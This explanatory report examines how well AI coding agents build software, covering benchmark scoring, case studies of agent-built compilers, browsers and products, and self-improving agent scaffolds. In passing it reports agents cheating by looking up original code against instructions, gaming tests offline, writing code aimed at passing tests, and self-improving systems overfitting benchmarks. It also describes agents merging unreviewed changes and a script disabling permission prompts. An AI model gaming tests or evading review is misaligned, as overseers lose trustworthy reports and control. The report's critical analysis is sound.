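Some of the difference is understandable, because a solution that fails a quarter of its tests is missing features and should be shorter. The originals had also been developed over a median of about eight years by many people who needed to work on separate parts. Still, long functions in a single file are harder to review and change safely. These results come from models released before May 2026, and newer ones may organise their code differently.

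### Why nearly right is common and fully right is rare

If a program has n tests and passes each with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it passes all of them is

P(all pass) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 200, this comes to 13%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of tests, which varies widely across the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hidden tests in the median task | All pass, at 99% per test | All pass, at 99.9% per test |
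|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-SWE | 38 | 68% | 96% |
| Zero2Repo | 320 | 4% | 73% |
| ProgramBench | 770 | 0.04% | 46% |

An agent with the same small error rate per test would score well on one benchmark and very badly on another. This probably explains part of ProgramBench's low scores, but it can't explain all of it, because a single test in E2E-SWE may cover more behaviour than one in ProgramBench.

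Near misses are common on Zero2Repo. Of its 306 runs, 172 failed, and 121 of those produced a program that could be run through all the hidden tests. In 95 of the 121, the program passed at least 90% of the tests, and in 23 it passed at least 99%. Opus 5.5 in OpenCode failed one task despite passing 387 of 388 tests.

The other 51 runs failed for different reasons. The agent ran out of time in 28, ended its session without submitting anything in 19, and hit a limit on reasoning in three. In the last run, an interruption stopped the tests. These failures show that the agent couldn't finish the job, but they provide little evidence about how good its code was.

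Real tests are not independent, because many of them run the same code. If the agent gets a shared function wrong, every test that uses it may fail. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra failed 14 of 5,791 hidden tests across all 17 tasks. If those failures had been spread at random, only about eight of the 17 programs would have passed every test. In fact 15 did, because 12 of the failures were in a navigation program and the other two were in a parser for YAML, another format for configuration files. The 12 failures in the navigation program could all come from a single wrong line. When failures cluster like this, the simple formula underestimates the chance that a program passes every test.

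Ding and colleagues defend all-or-nothing scoring by arguing that one missing behaviour can make a program unusable, which is true of some behaviours but not all. A TOML parser that reports the wrong kind of error in a rare case might serve its users well for years, while a payroll program that is wrong equally rarely could underpay somebody every month. Both programs would get the same failing score, so anyone who wants to use a nearly correct program has to find out which test failed and what depends on the behaviour it checks.

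### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, which in essence has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

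Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, chosen for illustration, the model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, and a model may finish a 12-hour task in much less time.

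A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes, before a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR later estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has few tasks that long. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound.

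One result from the MirrorCode benchmark looks inconsistent with horizons of this size. MirrorCode, run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also tests whether agents can rebuild existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, and even two weeks is about 80 working hours, far more than 16 hours.

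Both findings can be right, because a time horizon describes average performance over many kinds of task, while gotree is a single success. Rebuilding a program also suits agents unusually well, since they can check their version against the original's behaviour as they work and fix any differences. Epoch AI's figure is an estimate with a wide range, so it doesn't establish a horizon of several weeks.

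### What the scores leave out

None of these benchmarks leaves all five decisions, from goal to release, to the agent. The designers choose the goal and supply the tests that decide whether the program is correct. In Zero2Repo and E2E-SWE they also supply the specification. The median E2E-SWE specification is almost 17,000 characters long, and its writers knew exactly what the tests would check, whereas the orchard's manager wrote one sentence. Ding and colleagues describe their benchmark as the second stage of a process in which a person and a model first work out the specification together. A score of 67.7% therefore doesn't measure how likely an agent is to produce the program someone wants from a short request.

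The models may also have seen the answers. All three benchmarks use public projects, and their code may be in the models' training data. To look for copying, Ding and colleagues split each program into every possible run of 12 consecutive tokens. They then measured what share of the runs in the agent's code, G₁₂, also appeared in the original's, R₁₂:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

Claude Opus 5's containment was above 50% on 25 of the 186 tasks and peaked at almost 98%, which is hard to explain without memorisation. But copying seems to have helped its score very little. Its success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on those 25 tasks than on the rest, which adds only about one point to its overall result. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its containment never exceeded 15%.

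A model could still remember a project's design without reproducing its text, and the containment measure would miss that. Zero2Repo allows a rough check because its first 11 tasks deliberately use well-known projects. The 18 combinations succeeded in 51% of their attempts at those tasks and 31% of their attempts at the six later ones. Familiarity could explain the difference, but the later tasks are also mostly in languages other than Python and may be harder.

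Agents with internet access can look up the original code instead of remembering it. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues allowed access but told the models not to cheat, a panel of language models flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models tested. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain. ProgramBench now blocks internet access, but Snorkel AI (2026), a company that builds benchmarks, notes that the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the test offline.

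The hidden tests also don't measure whether another programmer, or the same agent a month later, can add a feature without breaking an old one. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use either, so a program could pass every test and still be too slow to use.

SlopCodeBench, listed in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, tests more directly how well agents maintain code. Its 36 problems contain 196 checkpoints, and at each one the agent must extend its earlier code to meet new requirements. At its highest listed setting, GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed the core tests at 69.4% of the checkpoints but met the strictest standard at only 16.3%. The same model and scaffold solved 15 of Zero2Repo's 17 tasks, so an agent that is good at building a program once may still be poor at changing it repeatedly.

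## What have agents built in practice, and what did people still do?

Benchmark designers set the goal and the tests in advance, but on a real project somebody has to decide what to build, write the tests and judge when the result is good enough to use. Agents wrote all or nearly all of the code in five large projects from 2026: a C compiler, a web browser, an internal product at OpenAI, a new version of the JavaScript program Bun, and the advertising system in ChatGPT. In the most detailed accounts, people chose the goal and then spent much of their time on tests and other feedback for the agents.

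### Anthropic's C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions that a processor can run. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote about 100,000 lines in another language, Rust, over two weeks. They used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions at a total cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build version 6.9 of Linux, the core of many operating systems, for three families of processor.

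Claude Code normally stops after a while and waits for a person to reply. To avoid this, Carlini wrote a short script that starts a new session whenever the last one ends, forever. Every session begins with the same prompt to split the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work and carry on until the result is perfect. Sessions don't carry over any memory, so agents also had to keep notes and progress files up to date for the next agent. The script turns off Claude Code's requests for permission, so Carlini ran every agent in a container. One agent still ended its own loop by accident when it killed the type of process that was running it.

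To avoid doing the same work twice, each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that stores and combines their changes, forced the second one to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. No agent was in charge, and most of them took whichever problem looked most obvious, though Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

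This worked well as long as there were many separate failing tests to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But Linux is a single huge program, so when the agents tried to compile it, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, a mature free compiler, as a reference. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the test program could compile some of the selected files with GCC instead and try again. If one file in a selection of 1,000 causes the failure, and each attempt rules out half of those remaining, ten attempts are enough to find it.

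The random selections also kept the agents apart. If each agent's selection contains a fraction f of all the files, the chance that two agents both receive a particular faulty file is

P(both) = f²

With f at 5%, that is 1 in 400, so two agents would rarely work on the same bug. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required another search.

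Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. He also had to adapt the tests to the model's limits. Long output fills up the text that a model can take in at once, so his tests print a few lines and save the rest to a file. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that runs only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent gets a different sample, which stays the same from run to run so that the agent can see whether it has broken anything.

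Carlini's description of the agents as working without active human intervention is true of the individual sessions but misleading about the project as a whole. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader who pointed out that an engineer kept redesigning the tests and worked out how to proceed when all 16 agents were stuck. The $20,000 figure also leaves out Carlini's own time.

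Carlini acknowledges several limitations in the compiler. PCs start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. Some C projects don't compile at all. The programs it does compile run less efficiently than they would with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, with limited success, and new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

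*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is the most useful outside review. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, read the agents' code and its history. He found a coherent, very well documented design that follows standard textbook practice, and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He saw nothing new in it. He also found choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, so he expects the compiler to handle code outside its test suite badly. He thinks its list of reported bugs confirms this.

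Lattner's finding makes the 99% pass rate weaker evidence of how the compiler will handle new code, because the agents could run those tests as often as they liked. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Lattner believes they had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM in training and had in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. If so, the project is good evidence that agents can rebuild a well-understood kind of program, but weaker evidence that they could design an unfamiliar one.

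### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, gave a larger team of agents a larger program to build. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first attempts went badly. Agents claimed tasks through locks in one shared file, but they held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. When Lin replaced the locks with a looser scheme, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's locks may have worked better because each task had its own file, so agents did not have to queue for the same one.

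Lin then divided the agents by role. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete those tasks without considering the rest of the project, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of Rust. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. After a run had started, nobody could steer it, and people could only stop it.

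Without a person to correct them, the agents relied on three kinds of feedback. They could look up what a browser should do in the official web standards, which Lin had put in the project's folders. They compared screenshots of their pages with correct images. They also had the Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of faulty code before it runs.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced the browser on X, writing that it "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week with no human intervention, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a bolder claim by Truell that the browser has more than three million lines of code, a rendering engine written from scratch, and a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive.

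Programmers soon looked at the code. On 16 January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor had provided no working version, no build instructions and no demonstration that others could repeat. nindalf complained that the code didn't compile, and listed existing libraries that it used to read web pages and run JavaScript. Two came from Servo, an open-source browser project written by people. Stefan Todoran, quoted by Software Improvement Group, found that the agents' own planning documents treated Servo and Google's Chromium as guides.

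The browser did run. A week after the first criticism, Lin showed Willison the browser displaying Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page, which were usable but slow to appear. Willison had also tried it himself. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine. Another agent had added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap, to be removed later.

The description "from scratch" was therefore wrong for several important parts, including some of the code that arranges items on a page. nindalf's conclusion that the browser was just Servo with extra steps is also too strong, because a list of libraries doesn't show how much the agents wrote around them. Lin accepted that the agents had borrowed code they should perhaps have written, and attributed this to his instructions, which never specified which libraries they could use.

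The failure to compile may also have resulted from a choice. Lin let agents submit code with small errors, because requiring every change to compile would have left other agents waiting. He told Willison that the error rate stayed steady and that agents usually fixed errors within a few changes. With thousands of changes an hour, an outsider who downloaded the latest version could easily get a broken one. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, and Lin never meant the browser for everyday use, but it would be a poor way to publish software that people depend on.

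### OpenAI's internal product

The compiler and the browser were experiments, but *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that hundreds of people at OpenAI have used. Ryan Lopopolo's team started with an empty folder in late August 2025 and made a rule that no person would write any code. Five months later, the product had about a million lines, including tests and documentation, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

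Over those months, the agents merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the main code. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. The code grew by about 670 lines per pull request, so an engineer who wanted to read everything would have faced more than 2,300 new lines a day.

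Engineers could review a change but didn't have to. Codex checked its own work, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until all of them approved it. Codex often merged the change itself. The engineers decided what mattered most, turned users' comments into criteria that a change had to meet, and checked the outcome. When an agent got stuck, the engineers worked out what it lacked, such as a tool or a document, and had Codex add it.

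Progress was slow at first, and Lopopolo blames the environment, not the model, because the agents couldn't see enough of what they were building. As the agents got faster, the people testing the product couldn't keep up, so the team gave Codex the tools to test it. Codex can now start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it in a browser, take screenshots and search its logs. An engineer can ask for a measurable result, such as a service starting in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can check whether it has succeeded.

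The team also had to record in the project's files what colleagues would normally tell one another, because an agent can't learn about a decision from a chat thread or an engineer's memory. One long instruction file didn't work, because it left less room in the agent's context for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that lists where to find everything else.

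### Why agent-written code drifts

Codex copies patterns in the existing code, including bad ones. Each copy makes the pattern more common, so the next agent is more likely to copy it. Over time the design drifts from what anyone intended, even if every change looks acceptable. Carlini saw a version of this problem in his agents, which often rewrote functions that already existed.

For a while, Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up, which took a fifth of its working week and still wasn't enough. A simple model shows why a fixed amount of cleaning falls behind. Let D be the number of bad patterns in the code, g the rate at which agents copy them each week, and c the number that people remove:

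D_next = (1 + g) · D − c

With invented values of 10% for g and 20 for c, cleaning keeps pace only while D is below 200. Above that, agents add more than 20 bad patterns a week, and the backlog grows faster every week. Faster agents would raise g, but people would still have only one Friday a week for cleaning.

OpenAI's team dealt with this in two ways. It first turned its design rules into linters, programs that inspect code without running it. The code for each business area has fixed layers, from basic data types up to the screens that users see, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Other rules cover data type names and file sizes. When a change breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing it, which the agent reads before trying again. Lopopolo notes that most companies put off such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers,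 but that a team of agents needs it early.

The team then gave the cleanup to agents as well. On a regular schedule, Codex looks for code that breaks the rules, updates a quality grade for each part of the product and proposes small repairs. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code. In the model, c now grows with the number of agents and no longer depends on how much time the engineers can spare on Fridays.

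Lin also writes about drift, but he means agents that lose track of their task during a long run. His remedy is to restart them periodically, which does not fix bad patterns already in the code.

Linters can enforce only the rules that somebody has thought to write. The orchard's rainfall function could follow every design rule and still make a wet week look dry. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, observes that OpenAI's measures all aim to keep the code maintainable, and she finds no account of how the team checks that the product does what it should. Lopopolo describes Codex reproducing bugs in the running product and recording videos of the repair, but there the agent is checking its own work, and he gives no figures for faults that reached users.

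No one knows how well these methods work over many years, as Lopopolo acknowledges. The product was five months old when he said this.

### Bun and ChatGPT's advertising system

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, moved from the language Zig to Rust in July 2026. Agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Porting should suit agents well because, as with gotree, they can check the new program against the old one. Lattner lists rewrites and translations among the tasks AI is taking over fastest. Cursor used agents for a similar job, replacing the framework behind its own product's screens. They took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new version passed Cursor's early automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

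OpenAI's advertising system for ChatGPT is the most commercial of the five projects. OpenAI engineer Brian Yang described it in November 2026 at QCon San Francisco, a conference for software engineers. According to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), Codex agents built the product with no human-written code. Yang's team relied on several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents, and batched reviews of pull requests. He named two kinds of failure, low-quality code ("slop") and unsafe actions by agents. He advised adopting agents gradually and compared the engineer's new role to a manager's.

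The talk's title is easy to misread. Yang writes in the abstract (QCon, 2026) that the product reached more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. This measure projects current income over a full year, so the product was earning about $2 million a week by then. The six weeks describe how fast revenue grew and don't show how long the agents took to write the code. The revenue is also weak evidence of the code's quality, since advertisers were paying to reach ChatGPT's users.

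### Who made the five decisions?

The table covers the four projects whose accounts describe how people and agents shared the work. Bun's size and speed don't show who tested the port or decided to release it.

| Decision | C compiler | Cursor's browser | OpenAI's internal product | ChatGPT's advertising system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Carlini | Lin | The engineers | People at OpenAI |
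| Who wrote the specification? | Carlini in outline; GCC and existing tests supplied the detail | Web standards bodies; agents filled the gaps | Engineers set the criteria; agents wrote the documents | People set the intent, architecture and constraints |
| Who wrote the code? | Agents | Agents, with libraries they chose | Agents | Agents |
| Who checked it? | Agents, using tests that Carlini assembled | Agents, using screenshots and the Rust compiler | Mostly other agents | Layered tests, with reviews in batches |
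| Who released it? | Anthropic, as research | Cursor, as research | Agents merged many changes themselves | People |

Agents wrote the code in all four projects, but the projects differ much more in how that code was checked and released. In OpenAI's internal product, a change can go from a one-line request to the main code without a person reading it. In Yang's account, people still make the release decisions, although he works at the same company and uses the same agent. How much people are involved therefore seems to depend at least partly on what each team decided, not only on what the model could do. A mistake in a system that charges advertisers is also likely to do more damage than one in an internal tool.

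No agent chose the overall goal in any of these projects, but agents made many smaller choices. Cursor's planner agents decided which parts of the browser to build next, and one agent's decision to turn off JavaScript visibly affected the finished product.

The Performance Factory, which OpenAI uses to keep ChatGPT fast, comes closest to an agent that finds its own work. When a service slows down, an automatic alert opens a task. An agent investigates and proposes a repair, an engineer reviews it, and after release another agent checks whether the speed has recovered. In just over three months, the system handled more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600. Nobody requests each repair, but engineers chose speed as the goal, wrote the agents' instructions and defined the workflow.

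### Why so much of the human work went into tests

An agent that works for days without a person needs another way to detect its mistakes. In these projects, that was nearly always a test or measurement that people had set up. Yang described a typical case in his talk, a slow request in a live product. The agent can measure the delay, try a change, rerun the tests and keep the change only if the delay falls and nothing else breaks. Anthropic's agents had a similar check when they could use GCC to identify which files were at fault.

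Where the feedback was poor, the agents got stuck or did something nobody wanted. One test of the whole Linux system gave 16 agents the same failure and no way to divide the work. Cursor's screenshots could show whether a page looked right, but not whether an agent had borrowed the code that drew it. Lattner's criticism of the compiler fits this pattern, since its agents did better at what the tests measured than at everything else.

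Lattner adds that nobody can write a test for an idea that doesn't exist yet. He expects agents to be much better at building known kinds of software than at inventing new ones. A compiler and a browser are unusually favourable projects because both have detailed published standards and decades of earlier programs to learn from, which most companies' software doesn't have.

Good tests aren't always enough, though. The 32-kilobyte limit on Linux's start-up code was a clear target, and Opus 4.6 still couldn't meet it. Cursor's first team of agents stalled because of how they shared out the work. They didn't release their locks, and better tests wouldn't have fixed that. Newer models may well overcome some of these limits, since the models behind the compiler and the browser are both several releases old.

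None of the accounts includes the hours people spent on tests and rules, so it is hard to tell how much labour the agents saved overall. Lopopolo's estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time is the only one, and no second team wrote the same product by hand for comparison.

### How much could outsiders check?

Nearly all these accounts come from companies that sell coding agents or the models behind them. These companies have a reason to publish their successes, and they might never have written about a similar project that failed. Böckeler points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe that AI can maintain its own code.

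Anthropic and Cursor published their code, so outsiders could examine it. Lattner found that Anthropic's compiler relied on its tests, and critics of Cursor's browser found borrowed libraries that Truell's announcement hadn't mentioned. OpenAI's two products are closed, so nobody outside the company can count their bugs or see how well the clean-up agents work, and Böckeler could comment only on what Lopopolo chose to write. As a result, there is less independent evidence about these two products, which have real users, than about the compiler and the browser, which were experiments.

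Broader data is less encouraging than the companies' accounts. At its 2026 World's Fair, AI Engineer (2026) hosted a talk on why "software factories" fail, in which the speaker showed data from the company Faros on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. High AI use was associated with 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more incidents, such as outages, per pull request. The figures don't prove that AI caused the increase, because teams that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways. They also cover every kind of AI use, including teams without anything like OpenAI's linters and clean-up agents, so they can't show whether a carefully run project would have the same problems.

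## How does writing software differ from improving the model?

Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weights after writing Anthropic's C compiler as before. In an agent A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, writing an app like the compiler changes neither part. Storing a tool or rewriting the control loop changes Σ, and only training changes θ.

One project can involve more than one kind of change. OpenAI's Codex agents wrote a product while working from a short instruction file that every later run could read. Deleting the product would leave Codex as capable as before, but deleting the instruction file would make it worse at that project, because the file was part of Σ.

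Ren and colleagues separate two ways in which an agent can improve itself. It can edit its own scaffold directly, and the edit takes effect as soon as a run loads it. Or its work can supply training material, such as solved tasks and scores, from which a separate procedure computes new weights:

Scaffold change: (θ, Σ) → (θ, Σ′)

Training: (θ, Σ) → (θ′, Σ)

Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse than training, which costs more and can alter how the model responds to everything.

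### Three levels of change

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods and divides the scaffold into two levels, assets and architecture, with the model as a third. Assets are what the agent can use, such as memories, tools and written procedures. Architecture is the software that controls how and when the agent uses them, including how several agents share the work.

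| Level | Example | Methods surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Live-SWE-agent writes small utilities while it fixes a bug and calls them in later steps | 51 |
| Architecture | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of its own scaffold | 43 |
| Model | Agent-RLVR trains a model on feedback from coding tasks | 14 |

The orchard's rainfall tool is an asset. If the agent edited its control loop to always run tests before a major rewrite, it would be changing its architecture.

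Only six of the 75 methods from 2026 mainly change the model. These counts show what researchers are working on but don't measure which level works best.

Zhou and colleagues also set a stricter standard than most for calling a change an improvement. The agent must keep the change and use it later, and its later work must get better as a result. They define the average gain as

ΔJ = E[ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ]

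Here s is the score on task q, A and A′ are the agent before and after the change, and B is the budget both must keep to. Without an equal budget, an agent could appear to improve just by making more attempts. Saving a lesson doesn't guarantee improvement. For example, CTIM-Rover gave an existing coding agent memories from earlier repairs, and the agent did no better than without them. CTIM-Rover's developers suspect the memories distracted the agent.

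### How an agent improves its own scaffold

Most systems that rewrite their own scaffold follow the same basic algorithm:

1. Keep an archive of agents, starting with one.
2. Choose an agent from the archive as the parent.
3. Give the parent its own source code and the record of a task it failed, and let it edit the code.
4. Test the edited copy, called the child, on programming tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive or discard it, then return to step 2.

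The idea of an AI system that rewrites its own code is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would increase its expected future reward. Practical systems rely on tests because nobody can produce such proofs for an ordinary coding agent.

STOP, the "Self-Taught Optimizer" of 2023, used a language model to improve its own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) added an archive of earlier agents, so the search can go back to an older agent if a newer line stops improving. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) changed how the system chooses which agent to modify next. All three left the model's weights fixed.

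DGM chooses parents by their benchmark performance. HGM also counts the results of an agent's descendants, because an agent with a modest score may still lead to good ones. If an agent and its descendants have n_s successes and n_f failures in total, HGM draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + n_s), κ(1 + n_f))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The constant κ sets how much chance matters. Suppose agent A solved 14 of 20 tasks, but its family's total is only 34 of 80. Agent B solved 11 of 20, and its family's total is 56 of 80. The averages of the two distributions are 43% and 70%, so HGM would usually edit B, while DGM would tend to prefer A. HGM's rule comes closer to measuring the recursive part of self-improvement, since it rewards agents whose line of edits turns out well.

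*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes step 3. An agent that sees only one failure may fix a problem specific to that task and leave a general weakness in place. The paper's system, MGM, can therefore show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. This requires no extra tests because the attempts are already recorded.

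MGM raised a coding agent's scores more than HGM did when both used the same fixed model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 test runs and 24 edits. On a subset of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM raised it to 93.2%. On real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and MGM raised it to 78.3%.

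MGM's scaffold from the SWE-bench runs also helped a different model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the scaffold scored 75.0%, compared with 45.0% for the original scaffold. That agent used none of Qwen's weights, so the improvement must have been in Σ.

The size of MGM's lead is less certain, because each subset has only 60 tasks and Liu and colleagues ran few repeats. When they removed the comparisons between different agents, MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM, even though it still had one more kind of edit than HGM. Luck may therefore account for several points of the differences.

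### Better at the job, or better at the test?

An agent that keeps whatever changes score well on 60 tasks may become good at those 60 tasks and little else. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to avoid this by removing the tasks from the improvement process. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent agent. It then compares the seven programs and rewrites the parts that work together as a single new agent. Simple checks confirm that the new agent starts and can call its tools, but no one measures how well it solves problems until the end.

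The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the fixed model. DGM and HGM used SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their changes. All the agents were then tested on two other benchmarks without further changes.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

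DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere, which suggests they had mostly adapted to the test. The contrast was weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where HGM gained six and eight points on the other benchmarks and DGM gained six points on one of them. Ren, Rong and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, though they repeated each DeepSeek run three times.

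An experiment in ELITE supports the same conclusion. When the system tested its seven child agents and kept the one that scored best, that agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the starting agent.

Scaffold changes still help recent models. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting scaffold, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3% and the other two scores by eight and six points.

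There is little sign so far that each improvement helps the agent make the next. In one closely examined DeepSeek run, the first accepted edit raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted edits added a total of only five points, and two of those four made the agent worse. The run shows no sign of acceleration, but it doesn't rule out recursive improvement, because a score near the top of the scale has less room to rise.

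An agent can also damage itself. One of the seven children in that run's first accepted step scored 3.3%. When the team removed the simple checks from ELITE, the final agents averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, compared with the starting agent's 62.7%.

### What training adds

The system in *SIA* can change both an agent's scaffold and its model. The agent it tries to improve runs on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full record of the first agent's work and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the model. In all three reported tasks, it rewrote the scaffold first and switched to training when the score stopped rising.

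The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights in place and learns a small correction to them. For a table M of n × n weights, the new table is

M′ = M + UV

where U has n rows and r columns, and V has r rows and n columns. SIA used r = 32. If n were 4,096, the correction would contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in M. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts.

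| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold changes, then training | Share of total gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Speeding up a graphics-chip program (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

Changes to the scaffold accounted for most of the gain on two tasks. They barely helped on the third, the graphics-chip task, where training then cut the running time from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017.

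The shares don't measure how much each route could achieve by itself. Training always came after the scaffold had produced the easier gains, and no version of the experiment used training alone. The training stage also gave the system many more attempts.

*SIA* describes the weight changes as adding knowledge that no scaffold edit could supply, but the gene-activity result doesn't support this. The gain there came from two lines of code that round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Anyone could have put those lines in the scaffold, so the result shows only that the scaffold search failed to find them.

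The 70.1% score on criminal charges may also be too high. The system's training rewards came from running programs on the test cases, so the score doesn't show how well the agent would do on new cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose every change to another agent but never changed itself, so the system improved that agent without getting better at improving agents. *SIA* leaves that second kind of improvement to future work.

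### Do frozen weights set a limit?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, accept that there is an eventual limit to how much an agent can improve by rewriting its scaffold if no one retrains the model. But they argue that this limit makes the agent less predictable than people might expect. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful.

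Their argument uses a score V(z) between 0 and 1 for the quality of a program z. Suppose that each round t of revision raises the expected quality by at least η_t. If V*(W) is the best quality that any scaffold built by the model can reach with weights W (θ in the earlier notation), then after T rounds

V(z₀) + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ E[V(z_T)] ≤ V*(W)

The total gain can't exceed the ceiling, V*(W), minus the starting value, V(z₀), so the individual gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.90 can gain at most 0.50.

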